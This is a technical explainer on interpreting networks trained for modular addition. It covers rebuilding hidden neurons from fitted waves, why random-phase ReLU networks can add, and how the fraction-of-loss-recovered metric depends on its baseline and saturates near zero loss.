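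An error rate of 1 is weaker evidence against the explanation than it sounds, though, because the test is strict. The second step produces ten values for each pair, a cosine and a sine of w_k(a+b) for each key frequency, and all ten have to round to the same decimal as the predicted values. In Nanda and colleagues' measurements, single waves in a + b explained about 96% of the variance along the ten output directions. For a cosine between −1 and 1, that leaves a typical error of about 0.14. With errors that large, each value would match less than a third of the time, and all ten would match on fewer than one pair in 100,000. If the linear maps were about as accurate, Palumbo and colleagues should have expected a mismatch on every pair. Their result therefore agrees with Nanda and colleagues' earlier measurements and is not evidence of a different algorithm. The typical size of the errors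 would be more informative than a count of exact matches.

### Do the errors add up?

In theory, small errors in each step can add up quickly. Suppose each step of a program differs from the network on 1% of inputs when tested by itself. Palumbo and colleagues prove that after n steps the program's values differ from the network's on at most n% of inputs, which guarantees nothing after 100 steps. If the errors are independent, the program would still match the network on about 37% of inputs after 100 steps. Replaceability has no similar guarantee without strong extra assumptions, such as that every step of the network can be run backwards.

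Their experimental evidence comes from a different network, a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, and each clause says that at least one of two conditions holds. Their program for it splits the formula into clauses, checks these against possible combinations of true and false, and answers yes if any check succeeds. Palumbo and colleagues then planted errors in the first step by swapping each clause for a random one 1% of the time, which affects nearly one formula in ten. These are the shares of formulas on which the final answer changed:

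| Test | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step replaced, original program | 4.18% | 1.28% | 0.43% |
| One step replaced, planted errors | 5.81% | 1.28% | 0.43% |
| All steps so far replaced, original program | 4.18% | 1.28% | 1.28% |
| All steps so far replaced, planted errors | 5.83% | 3.12% | 3.18% |

Tests of single steps detect the planted errors, but only in the step that contains them. They don't show how many of the errors reach the final answer. For example, the disagreement of the whole program is seven times the 0.43% for the third step.

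Adding up the three single-step rates overestimates the rate for the whole program, giving 7.5% instead of 3.18%, because many wrong clauses don't change a yes-or-no answer. In the original program, replacing the first two steps even changed fewer answers than replacing the first alone. Palumbo and colleagues similarly note that worst-case estimates would have made their explanation look much less reliable than it was. Single-step results therefore don't determine the result for the whole program, though we can't tell from one network with planted errors how common compounding is.

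The explanation of modular addition has only three steps, and the prefix tests found no mismatches in the answers, so compounding errors don't seem to be a problem. Palumbo and colleagues also say that Nanda and colleagues tested only single components. That is true of the tests on the sigmoid and the ten directions, but not of the others. The polynomials are functions of a and b, so using them for 433 neurons also replaces the computation that feeds into those neurons. The fitted formula for the logits replaces the entire network, and its loss is low enough to rule out any wrong answers on the held-out pairs. Neither group reports the loss when the weights on both sides of the hidden neurons are idealized and the ReLU between them is kept.

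## Can a whole network be rebuilt from fitted waves?

In a network with one hidden layer and no attention, you can replace the weights on both sides of the ReLU with waves. The blogger who trained the 100-neuron network at p = 113 did this for most of its neurons. The input weights for a and for b fit cosines of the same frequency and size but different phases, and the phase of the output weights was very close to the sum of the two input phases. The network still got over 80% of pairs right after fitted cosines replaced the weights of more than 90% of the neurons.

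Guessing would get less than 1% of the answers right, so the cosines capture most of what the network needs. But the original network was almost perfect, and losing up to a fifth of the answers is a much larger drop than any of the successful replacements caused in the transformer. This may be partly because the network has only 100 neurons for 56 possible frequencies, which leaves few other neurons to average out the errors in each fit.

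In the blogger's untrained network of 512 neurons, which added perfectly, each output phase was also the sum of the two input phases. A network built the same way with 256 neurons got more than 95% of pairs right.

### Replacing every neuron at once

Swaroop replaced the input and output weights of all 256 neurons in networks that add modulo 97. The experiment covered 15 random seeds and several levels of label noise, from no wrong training labels to 30%. Each network had three rebuilt versions: one with cosines throughout, one with square waves as input weights and cosines as output weights, and one with square waves throughout. These are the average shares of held-out pairs that each version got right, with amplitudes of 1 and no biases:

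| Network | Original | Cosines throughout | Square in, cosine out | Squares throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, correct labels | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.92% | 98.4% |
| Fully trained, 10% wrong labels | 55.2% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 95.9% |
| Fully trained, 30% wrong labels | 0.40% | 94.3% | 95.8% | 88.8% |
| Memorization checkpoint, correct labels | 0.00% | 81.0% | 85.2% | 73.6% |
| Memorization checkpoint, 30% wrong labels | 0.10% | 61.4% | 67.6% | 56.2% |

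For fully trained networks with correct labels, rebuilding with cosines adds about two mistakes per 10,000 pairs. With wrong labels, the original networks get much worse and the rebuilt ones only a little worse.

As a control, Swaroop applied the same procedure to random weights. The resulting network got about one answer in 97 right, the same as guessing. So the procedure alone doesn't create the ability to add, and training must already have put something useful into the frequencies and phases, even at the memorization checkpoints.

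At those checkpoints, keeping the learned amplitudes, offsets and biases lowers the accuracy of the version with square inputs from 85% to 55%, a drop similar to the one for cosines. Swaroop attributes this to the amplitudes not yet being uniform and the biases not yet being small. At the end of training, even with 30% wrong labels, keeping them lowers that version's accuracy only from 95.8% to 95.1%.

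### Why a network of random waves can add

Gromov (2023) gave the original recipe for such a network in *Grokking modular arithmetic*. Its neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU, and all their weights are cosines. The phases φ_a and φ_b are random, and the output phase is φ_out = φ_a + φ_b.

Squaring cos(w_k a + φ_a) + cos(w_k b + φ_b) gives a constant and waves in 2a, 2b, a + b and a − b. The output weights then multiply each of these by a wave in the candidate answer c. The phases cancel completely in only one of the resulting terms, cos(w_k(a+b−c)). This term is therefore the same for every neuron of a given frequency, so it adds up across neurons. The other terms keep a random phase, so they mostly cancel in a wide network. McCracken and colleagues note that later work proved this solution maximizes the margin.

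Gromov found that the same weights also work with ReLU, given more neurons, but had no proof. Swaroop supplied one by working out what an average ReLU neuron contributes to each logit. Let A = w_k a + φ_a and B = w_k b + φ_b be the two angles inside a neuron. Its output weight for candidate c is cos(w_k c + φ_a + φ_b), which equals cos(A + B + Δ) with Δ = w_k(c − a − b). At the right answer, Δ is a whole number of turns and has no effect. The neuron therefore adds

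ReLU(cos A + cos B) · cos(A + B + Δ)

to the logit for c.

If A is 10° and B is 20°, the ReLU outputs 1.92 and the output weight for the correct answer is cos 30° = 0.87, so the neuron raises the correct answer's logit by 1.67. If both angles are 80°, the input is still positive, at 0.35, but the output weight is cos 160° = −0.94, so the neuron lowers that logit by 0.33. A single neuron can therefore push the answer the wrong way, but the result depends on the average over all phases.

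With random phases, A and B are equally likely to be any pair of angles. The average then takes three steps:

1. Set u = (A + B)/2 and v = (A − B)/2, so that cos A + cos B = 2 cos u cos v.
2. The ReLU passes this on only when it is positive, which happens when u and v both lie between −π/2 and π/2. That covers half of all cases.
3. The average then splits into two integrals, (1/π²) · ∫ cos v dv · ∫ cos u cos(2u + Δ) du, both taken from −π/2 to π/2. The first integral is 2 and the second is (2/3) cos Δ.

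The average contribution is therefore (4/(3π²)) cos Δ, or about 0.135 cos Δ. This is the clock form, because cos Δ equals cos(w_k(a+b−c)). The neurons that produce it only add one wave in a to one wave in b before the ReLU.

The result depends on a and b having independent phases. If every neuron has the same phase for both, v has the fixed value w_k(a − b)/2, and averaging over u alone gives the pizza form, (2/(3π)) |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| cos Δ. The same kind of neuron can therefore produce either form, depending on how the phases vary across the network.

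He and colleagues show what the extra factor does in networks with shared phases whose neurons square their input. If all frequencies are equally common, the logits have a main peak at a + b and peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For a = 3 and b = 6 with p = 7, the main peak is at 2 and the smaller ones are at 6 and 5. The network still adds correctly, but with a smaller margin.

### How width averages out the noise

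One ReLU neuron contributes 0.135 to the right logit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.48, so the noise is more than three times the signal. Adding neurons helps because the signal grows in proportion to their number N, while the noise grows only with √N. With 256 neurons, the right logit averages about 35, with a standard deviation of about 8.

A wrong answer's logit is about as noisy, but its average is close to zero because Δ differs between frequencies and the cosines cancel. With 96 wrong answers, the largest wrong logit typically reaches about 20 by chance. The right answer's logit is usually well above the largest wrong one, but occasionally falls below it.

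Swaroop measured how accuracy rises with width in networks built from random phases, using 40 seeds for each width:

| Hidden neurons | ReLU, cosines throughout | ReLU, square in, cosine out | Squaring, cosines throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13.2% | 19.4% | 61.5% |
| 64 | 36.5% | 44.5% | 95.6% |
| 96 | 58.5% | 65.2% | 99.7% |
| 192 | 92.2% | 94.2% | 100% |
| 256 | 97.9% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 512 | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |

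The averages above nearly predict these figures. If you treat the logits as independent and normally distributed, cosine networks with ReLU should get about 40% of pairs right with 64 neurons, 96% with 256 and 99.97% with 512.

The same calculation explains why ReLU needs more neurons than squaring. A squaring neuron contributes 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.03, so its signal-to-noise ratio is about 1.7 times that of a ReLU neuron. Because a network's ratio grows as √N, a ReLU network needs about three times as many neurons to match a squaring network. In the table, 96 ReLU neurons do about as well as 32 squaring ones.

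### What the learned phases add

Networks with random phases are a useful benchmark for the rebuilt ones because they have an even spread of frequencies and obey the rule φ_out = φ_a + φ_b, but contain nothing else that training might have found. At 256 neurons, a cosine network with random phases gets one pair in 48 wrong, while one rebuilt from a fully trained network gets one in 2,500 wrong. The gap is larger at 96 neurons, where networks with random phases reach 58.5% accuracy and Swaroop's rebuilt networks are close to 100%. Training therefore finds phases that cancel the unwanted terms better than random phases do. Gromov reached the same conclusion by comparing trained networks with the formula.

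The networks trained with 30% wrong labels don't pass this benchmark. Their rebuilt versions get 94.3% with cosines and 95.8% with square inputs, while random phases would give 97.9% and 98.5%. This is good evidence that the phase rule still holds after training on wrong labels, but it doesn't show that training tuned the phases any further.

At the memorization checkpoints, neurons follow the rule φ_out = φ_a + φ_b only loosely. If a neuron's output phase differs from φ_a + φ_b by an angle ε, its signal at the right answer shrinks by a factor of cos ε. The cosine version's 81% accuracy is about what 150 neurons with random phases would reach if they followed the rule exactly. For 256 neurons, that accuracy corresponds to a signal at about three quarters of full strength. Swaroop measured an average correlation of 0.68 between φ_out and φ_a + φ_b in three networks at this stage, which agrees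 fairly well with that estimate.

The 81% also suggests that Swaroop read each neuron's phases at a single frequency. At these checkpoints, most neurons don't yet share one dominant frequency across their three lists of weights. Reading each phase at the dominant frequency of its own list would have given those neurons unrelated phases, and the rebuilt networks would have done little better than guessing.

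Phases can line up at a frequency that doesn't yet dominate the weights. A possible explanation comes from an analysis by He and colleagues of squaring neurons with small starting weights. In that analysis, each frequency in a neuron grows independently of the others, and its phases move towards the rule as it grows. They also found that all the frequencies keep growing while a network memorizes, and that weight decay later removes all but the strongest. Picking out one frequency by hand from a memorization checkpoint similarly removes the others.

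The learned amplitudes undo part of this benefit. The cosine version that keeps them reaches 45% accuracy, about what 75 neurons with random phases would get. Matching the 81% takes twice as many. Very unequal amplitudes would have this effect, because a few strong neurons would dominate the sum and reduce the averaging.

### What the residual does

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) ran a similar test that kept the learned amplitudes. They trained ReLU networks of 17 to 4,097 neurons on half of all pairs at p = 113, with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in the output weights and kept only that frequency in all three lists. They also tested everything they had removed as a separate network, the residual.

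Even when 80% of the labels were wrong, the filtered networks came close to perfect accuracy on held-out pairs. The residual networks performed poorly on held-out pairs but still gave many of the wrong answers that the original network had memorized. The residual in these networks therefore stores exceptions to the rule and isn't just noise left over from training. The outputs of the two parts don't add up to the original network's output, because ReLU is nonlinear.

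Near-perfect accuracy is a weaker result in very wide networks. By the estimate above, 4,097 neurons of equal amplitude with a signal at only 35% of full strength could match 512 neurons that follow the phase rule exactly. So the phases could be much further off than at Swaroop's memorization checkpoints without affecting accuracy. Liu and Lu did find that errors in the phase rule generally grow with the share of wrong labels.

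They also tried to separate the rule from the memorized labels by removing whole neurons. This improved accuracy on held-out pairs much less than filtering did, and filtering the remaining neurons didn't close the gap. The same neurons seem to carry both the rule and the memorized labels, which favours splitting each neuron's weights over sorting whole neurons into good and bad.

In a transformer, Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output matrix. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, and the share of wrong training labels that the network reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training pairs fell only slightly, to 98.1%. Filtering separated generalization from memorization less cleanly than in the networks without attention, but this test filtered only one matrix.

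### Square waves or cosines?

With square waves as input weights, a ReLU neuron's two inputs are each 1 or −1, so it outputs 2 when both are positive and 0 otherwise. Swaroop calculates that each neuron contributes (2/π²) cos Δ on average, about 0.203 cos Δ, with a standard deviation of 0.68 at the right answer. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 7% higher than with cosines, the same gain as adding about 14% more neurons. Square-wave output weights lower the ratio, and with squaring neurons, cosines are best for all the weights.

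Swaroop suggests that ReLU networks learn square waves because square waves let them add more accurately. The advantage is hard to see in the fully trained networks with correct labels, where cosines did at least as well. But training lowers the loss rather than the number of mistakes, so a small gain in signal could still matter.

Networks rebuilt from cosines and from square waves both score well, so the scores can't be used to tell which shape the weights have. The Fourier transform of the weights is more informative. A perfect square wave contains waves at three and five times its main frequency, with 33% and 20% of the main amplitude. In Swaroop's widest networks, these waves had 22% and 7% of the main amplitude, and waves at other multiples of the main frequency had 4% to 6%. The learned weights are therefore somewhere between a cosine and a square wave.

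Swaroop also compared the errors of the two fits and found a highly significant difference between neurons with a clear wave and those without. This shows that the first group is closer to square waves than the second, but it doesn't by itself show that a square wave fits the first group better than a cosine does.

Other networks have smoother weights. He and colleagues found almost perfect cosines in ReLU networks at p = 23. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) found that a cosine in one number plus a cosine in the other nearly perfectly matched the neuron inputs of a two-layer transformer at p = 59. It isn't clear what makes the waves square, because the training conditions differ in many ways. For example, He and colleagues trained on all pairs and Swaroop on 30% of them.

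### Why the method fails for tanh

Swaroop also rebuilt networks with other activation functions. Fully trained networks with GELU, SiLU or squaring got almost every pair right after being rebuilt with cosines, and the squaring networks did so even at the memorization checkpoints. The exception was tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Rebuilding the tanh networks reduced their accuracy on held-out pairs from 99.6% to 0.8%, no better than guessing.

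The phases of the tanh networks follow the usual rule in some neurons and differ from it by half a turn in others. Swaroop leaves the reason to future work, but symmetry explains why the rebuilt networks fail. Changing the sign of tanh's input changes the sign of its output. Adding half a turn to both A and B therefore changes the sign of the neuron's input and output, but it increases A + B by a full turn, so the output weights stay the same. Every contribution to a logit then has an equal and opposite one at another pair of phases, and the average is exactly zero.

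Other experiments are consistent with this. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with x³, which has the same symmetry, accuracy in their trained network fell to 3.6%. When Liu and Lu replaced ReLU with max(0, −x), which lacks the symmetry, accuracy on held-out pairs stayed the same or improved. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports that tanh networks without biases generalize poorly.

The original tanh networks must break the symmetry, most likely through their biases, which the rebuilding procedure sets to zero. A negative bias moves a neuron to the part of the tanh curve that bends upwards, as ReLU does. A positive bias moves it to the part that bends downwards. This reverses the sign of the useful product of waves, which shifting the output phase by half a turn would correct. If the biases do break the symmetry this way, the sign of a neuron's bias should predict which version of the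 phase rule it follows, and rebuilt tanh networks should be able to add if they keep their learned biases.

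## How is the fraction of loss recovered computed, and why does it saturate?

A test loss such as 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ is hard to judge without knowing how badly the network could have done. The fraction of loss recovered therefore compares the loss after a replacement with two reference points, the original loss and a baseline loss:

fraction of loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with replacement) / (baseline loss − original loss).

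The baseline is the loss of a uniform guess, or of the network with the component destroyed. A score of 1, or 100%, means the replacement left the loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means it raised the loss to the baseline. With a baseline of 4.73, an original loss near zero and a loss of 0.5 after the replacement, the score is 4.23/4.73, or 89%. The score is above 1 if the replacement lowers the loss and below 0 if it raises the loss past the baseline.

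### From causal scrubbing to sparse autoencoders

An early use of the formula was in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a method for testing explanations of what a network computes. Suppose an explanation implies that a component responds only to whether a string of parentheses has as many opening as closing ones. Replacing the component's activation with one from another string that is the same in this respect should not increase the loss. The researchers made many such swaps at random, measured the loss and reported the percentage recovered. They saw the percentage as a convenient way to compare losses and didn't think it meant much as a fraction.

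Other researchers used the same formula to score sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for each input. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) runs a language model three times on 1,000 held-out passages of 128 tokens (words or parts of words), first unchanged, then with the activations at one layer set to zero, and then with those activations replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction. These runs give the original loss, the baseline loss and the loss with replacement. *ProtSAE* (2025), which applies autoencoders to protein models, rearranges the formula as 1 minus the share of the gap between the baseline and original losses that remains after replacement.

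*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), lists the fraction of loss recovered as a measure of completeness, meaning how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for. Its other two measures of completeness are the share of inputs on which the identified components have a meaningful effect and the unexplained variance in the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues note that the fraction of loss recovered "can take arbitrary values" and suggest developing a version that stays between 0 and 1.

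### A worse baseline gives a higher score

The fraction of loss recovered falls short of 1 by the loss the replacement adds, divided by the gap between the baseline and original losses. Doubling that gap halves the shortfall without improving the explanation.

Redwood Research's work on parentheses shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Their transformer classified strings as balanced or unbalanced with a loss of 0.0003. For the baseline they shuffled the labels, which made many of the network's confident answers wrong and raised the loss to 4.30. Their most detailed explanation had a loss of 1.22, which gives a score of 72%. But only 26% of the strings were balanced, and giving every string a 26% chance of being balanced has a loss of 0.573. With that as the baseline, the same explanation scores −113%, and their highest-scoring explanation falls from 93% to 48%.

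The explanation with the negative score still classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss is high largely because of confident mistakes, which are impossible when every string is given a 26% probability of being balanced. Confident mistakes also raise the loss of the shuffled baseline, so the baseline is easier to beat when the network is more confident.

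In modular addition, the uniform guess is the strictest baseline of this kind. Each of the 113 answers is right for exactly 113 of the 12,769 pairs, so no network that ignores its input can have an average loss below ln 113 ≈ 4.73 over all the pairs. Destroying a component usually gives a higher loss than that because the network remains confident. These are the scores that different baselines would give, using losses that Nanda and colleagues measured in their main transformer:

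| Baseline | Baseline loss | Score of a uniform guess | Score of a replacement with a loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 4.73 | 0% | 79% |
| Ten directions of W_L removed | 5.27 | 10% | 81% |
| Path around the attention heads set to zero | 19.1 | 75% | 95% |
| Output of the attention heads set to zero | 24.3 | 81% | 96% |

With the last baseline, a network that knows nothing about a or b would "recover" 81% of the loss.

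Mean ablation sets a component to its average activation instead of zero. This can do far less damage than zeroing it, and would do none for the path around the attention heads. In image networks, however, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing groups of activations was significantly less damaging than setting them to their averages.

Autoencoder papers still use both baselines. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses zero, while *SharedSAE* (2026) and *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) use the mean. Scores computed against different baselines aren't comparable.

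### High scores in language models

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) shows how measuring loss recovered against zero ablation can make a reconstruction look better than it is. An autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million directions, trained on GPT-4's activations, recovered 98.2% of the loss against this baseline. Yet with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

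Their explanation is that the zero baseline is far too easy to beat. The autoencoder replaced the residual stream, the running total of activations that later layers read from, and setting this to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. For example, if a language model's loss rose from 2 to 12 when the stream was set to zero, a score of 98.2% would mean that the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.18. That is a small part of the gap of 10, but language models need much more training to lower their loss by that much.

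Gao and colleagues proposed instead reporting the amount of training compute that would produce a model with the same loss. This is easier to interpret, but it requires a series of comparable models of different sizes, which most networks lack. Many researchers still use the older score. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), for example, treated values close to 1 as a sign that reconstruction was nearly lossless.

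In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the fraction of loss recovered ranged only from 0.92 to 0.97 across five dictionaries with the same training budget. Their scores for absorption, a fault in which a narrow direction replaces a broader one on some inputs, ranged from 0.29 to 0.63. The two scores measure different things, so the wider spread in absorption doesn't make the loss score wrong, but the loss score's narrow range makes it of little use for choosing between dictionaries.

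*Line of Sight* (2025) tested autoencoders in a model that handles both images and text. Their loss recovered was fairly competitive with results for text-only models, and using the reconstructions for image tokens alone reduced accuracy only slightly on visual question benchmarks. Using them for every token brought accuracy close to chance, and the model no longer gave coherent responses. This is probably because the autoencoders had trained mostly on image captions, while the benchmarks contain complex multiple-choice questions. High loss recovered on one kind of data may therefore not carry over to another.

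### What the transformer scores

In modular addition, scores can be close to 1 even with a strict baseline. With ln 113 as the baseline, replacing 433 neurons with polynomials in Nanda and colleagues' transformer recovers all but about 1.5 billionths of the gap. The four changes that lowered the loss have scores between 1.000000026 and 1.000000041, with the highest coming from replacing all the logits with the fitted formula. Removing the ten directions of W_L gives a score of −0.11.

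The fitted formula reduced the loss by 80%, but the score barely changed. A score above 1 means only that the formula does the task better than the network.

### Why the score saturates

The reason is saturation, the flattening of cross-entropy near zero. It is easiest to see if every wrong answer trails the right one by the same margin m. Softmax then gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + 112e^(−m)), so the loss is

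ln(1 + 112e^(−m)).

With a margin of 0, the loss is ln 113, the same as for a uniform guess. Raising the margin from 0 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.98, while raising it from 20 to 21 lowers the loss by only 0.00000015. As the margin grows, the loss falls at a rate equal to the total probability of the wrong answers, so once that probability is tiny, raising the margin further barely lowers the loss.

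The original loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a margin of about 20. The formula also gives the margin that each score allows:

| Fraction of loss recovered | Loss | Margin | Share of the original margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.36 | 2.5 | 12% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 5.2 | 26% |
| 99% | 0.047 | 7.7 | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.0047 | 10.1 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 0.00047 | 12.4 | 62% |
| 100% | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ | 20.0 | 100% |

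A network can therefore score 99% after losing about 60% of the margin, with a loss about 200,000 times the original. Each additional 9 in the score requires about 2.3 more units of margin, because e^2.3 is about 10. Rounded to two decimal places, the score is 1.00 for any margin above about 8.5.

Saturation is a separate problem from the one that Gao and colleagues described, where the score was high because the baseline was so bad. A language model can't predict the next word of a text with certainty, so its average loss stays well above zero and off the flat part of the curve. In modular addition, there is one right answer and the network is almost certain of it, so even the strictest baseline gives scores near 1.

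The 60% figure assumes equal margins, which is a simplification, and the margin could fall further. At the opposite extreme, only one wrong answer comes close on each pair, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). The original margin would then be 15.2, and it could drop by 80%, to 3.0, with the score still at 99%.

Margins can also differ from pair to pair. If a replacement made the network guess uniformly on 1% of the pairs and left the rest unchanged, the score would again be 99%. The same score can therefore result from a loss of confidence on every pair or from complete failure on about 89 of the held-out ones.

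### Scales that are more sensitive near zero

The simplest alternative is the raw increase in loss, which needs no baseline. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that removing 50 of an autoencoder's most important contributions from the language model Qwen-2.5-7B raised its loss by 5.65 per prediction. The raw increase is informative for a language model, but it doesn't help with modular addition, where the polynomials raised the transformer's loss by 7 × 10⁻⁹. That is as hard to interpret as a score of 0.9999999985.

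Three other scales are more sensitive when losses are small:

- **Ratio of losses.** Divide the loss with the replacement by the original loss. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) uses a version of this, the increase in loss divided by the original loss, which is the ratio minus 1.
- **Difference of log losses.** Take the natural logarithm of that ratio. For small losses, the equal-margin formula is close to 112e^(−m), so the difference is almost exactly the number of units of margin lost.
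- **Recovered margin.** Divide the margin with the replacement by the original margin. A uniform guess has a margin of zero, so it again scores 0.

The table below applies all of them to the same transformer, with margins calculated from the losses under the equal-margin assumption. The last three rows use the losses Balcells measured over all pairs.

| Change | Loss recovered | Ratio of losses | Difference of log losses | Recovered margin |
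|---|---|---|---|---|
| 433 neurons replaced with polynomials | 99.9999999% | 1.03 | 0.03 | 99.9% |
| Logits replaced with the fitted formula | 100.000004% | 0.20 | −1.63 | 108% |
| 433 neurons reduced to waves, other 79 removed | 99.99998% | 5.5 | 1.7 | 91% |
| 44 neurons at k = 14 removed | 99.996% | 990 | 6.9 | 66% |
| 64 neurons at k = 52 removed | 99.5% | 119,000 | 11.7 | 42% |

The last row shows saturation most clearly. Removing all the neurons assigned to one of the five key frequencies cuts the margin by more than half, yet the fraction of loss recovered is still 99.5%.

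The ratio has the opposite fault of making harmless changes look dramatic. Here, a loss 990 times the original is still only 0.0002. Ratios and log differences also depend on measuring tiny losses accurately, so they need double precision. Single-precision numbers just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, which is half the transformer's original loss. Neither scale works if the original loss rounds to zero.

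Recovered margin is easier to interpret, and measuring it directly from the logits doesn't require assuming equal margins. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) does this for language models. Its main weakness as a measure is that margins, like losses, depend on the scale of the logits, so it would be meaningless for Swaroop's rebuilt networks with amplitudes of 1.

Researchers who study circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, use a similar fraction. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) defines it as the share of a logit difference that a circuit recovers. This is the difference between the logits for the right answer and for the answer to an altered version of the question. The shared task uses the fraction to compute two scores. One increases with the fraction, which suits a search for components that help with the task. The other measures the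 fraction's distance from 1, which suits an attempt to explain everything the network does, including its mistakes.

Scores outside the range from 0 to 1 are common for individual questions. *Query Circuits* (2025) gives an example in which the right answer's margin over the wrong ones was −0.04 in the original model, −0.16 in the model with an altered question, and 0.10 in the circuit. The circuit's score is more than 2, mainly because the gap between the first two margins is so small. The paper proposes a bounded score, which is 1 minus the circuit's distance from the original model as a share of that gap, with a minimum of 0. The circuit in this example gets a bounded score of 0.

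This is the kind of bounded version that Barez and colleagues recommend for loss recovery. It would penalize a replacement equally for being better or worse than the original, but it would still saturate. The polynomials and the fitted formula both score within 41 billionths of 1 when it is applied to the losses. They score 99.9% and 92%, respectively, when it is applied to the margins in the table.

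## Why can accuracy and loss disagree about the same replacement?

Accuracy depends only on whether each pair's margin is positive, while loss also depends on how large the margin is. A few bad pairs can outweigh thousands of good ones in the average loss, so a replacement can have near-perfect accuracy and still have a high loss.

### Four replacements that split the two scores

Suppose four replacements changed the logits of Nanda and colleagues' transformer in the ways listed below. The scores cover all 12,769 pairs, with an original loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ and a uniform guess as the baseline.

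| Effect of the replacement | Accuracy | Mean loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer leads every wrong one by 0.1 on every pair | 100% | 4.63 | 2.1% |
| Every pair has 49% on the right answer and 51% on one wrong answer | 0% | 0.71 | 85% |
| One pair has a wrong answer with a loss of 5, and the rest don't change | 99.99% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.99% |
| All logits grow by 8% | 100% | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 100.000004% |

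If the correct answer's logit is 0.1 higher than each of the other 112 on every input, accuracy is 100%. But softmax gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.98%, compared with 0.88% for a uniform guess, so the loss is only slightly lower than it would be for guessing.

If the logits give the correct answer 49% probability and one wrong answer 51% on every pair, they rule out the other 111 wrong answers. This greatly reduces the loss, but accuracy is zero because the top-ranked answer is always wrong.

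The single mistake barely changes accuracy or loss recovered, but it raises the mean loss to about 1,600 times the original and accounts for 99.9% of the total loss. The two percentages agree here only because the mistake's loss of 5 is close to the loss of a uniform guess, 4.73. If the same mistake had a loss of 50, accuracy would stay at 99.99% and loss recovered would fall to 99.92%.

Pairs with low margins account for most of the mean loss even when every answer is correct, because loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. If half the pairs have a margin of 25 and half have a margin of 15, nearly all the loss comes from the pairs at 15. The average margin is 20, but the mean loss is 74 times what it would be if every pair had a margin of 20.

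Trained networks show similar gaps. Nanda and colleagues trained three transformers with a dropout rate of 0.5, which switched off a random half of the hidden neurons at each training step. All three got more than 99.95% of held-out pairs right, but two had test losses below 10⁻⁸ while the third had a test loss of 0.02.

With a dropout rate of 0.2, accuracy over all pairs averaged 99.7% and loss averaged 0.215. Those networks may have given the right answer a probability of about 81% on every pair, or a probability close to 100% on most pairs, with a loss of about 70 on each mistake. You would have to look at the loss on each pair to tell which.

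### Rescaling the logits

Increasing all logits by 8% multiplies every margin by the same positive number, so no answer changes. Under the equal-margin assumption, the transformer's margin rises from 20.0 to 21.6 and its loss falls by 80%. Loss fell by about as much when Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with their fitted formula. So loss can drop a lot without any change in how the network adds.

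Small errors in fitted amplitudes have the same effect. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, amplitudes that are 4% too large in both layers multiply the logits by 1.04 × 1.04, or about 1.08. If they are 4% too small, the loss rises to nearly five times the original.

When a network makes mistakes, larger logits can raise the loss. Suppose the right answer's logit leads by 20 on 99% of pairs, while on the other 1% a single wrong answer leads by 5. The mean loss is 0.050. Doubling the logits raises it to 0.10 and halving them lowers it to 0.031, while accuracy stays at 99%.

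Before comparing losses, then, one should either match the amplitudes to the learned ones or fit a single scale s to the replacement's logits. Choosing the s with the lowest loss doesn't work when every answer is right, because the loss keeps falling as s grows. A better choice is the s that brings the replacement's logits closest to the original ones by least squares:

s = Σ f g / Σ g²,

where f stands for the original logits and g for the replacement's, after subtracting each pair's mean logit from both. The sums run over all pairs and candidates. Confidence is part of what a network does, so it makes sense to report s as well as the loss after rescaling.

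For the fitted formula, s is exactly 1 because its coefficients come from a least-squares fit to the logits. Its logits have only 95% of the original variance, so the lower loss doesn't come from larger logits overall.

A more likely explanation is that the formula gives every input pair the same margin, because it depends only on a + b − c, whereas the original network's margins can vary. If the gaps between logits are roughly normally distributed across pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.8, removing that variation is enough to cut the mean loss by 80%. In that case, the loss improves because the formula leaves out something the network does.

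The original loss also depends partly on scale, because training rescales the logits. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that once a network fits all its training pairs, its updates mostly enlarge the logits without changing any predictions. They call this naïve loss minimization. Nanda and colleagues similarly describe scaling up the logits as the easiest way to lower the loss once accuracy is perfect.

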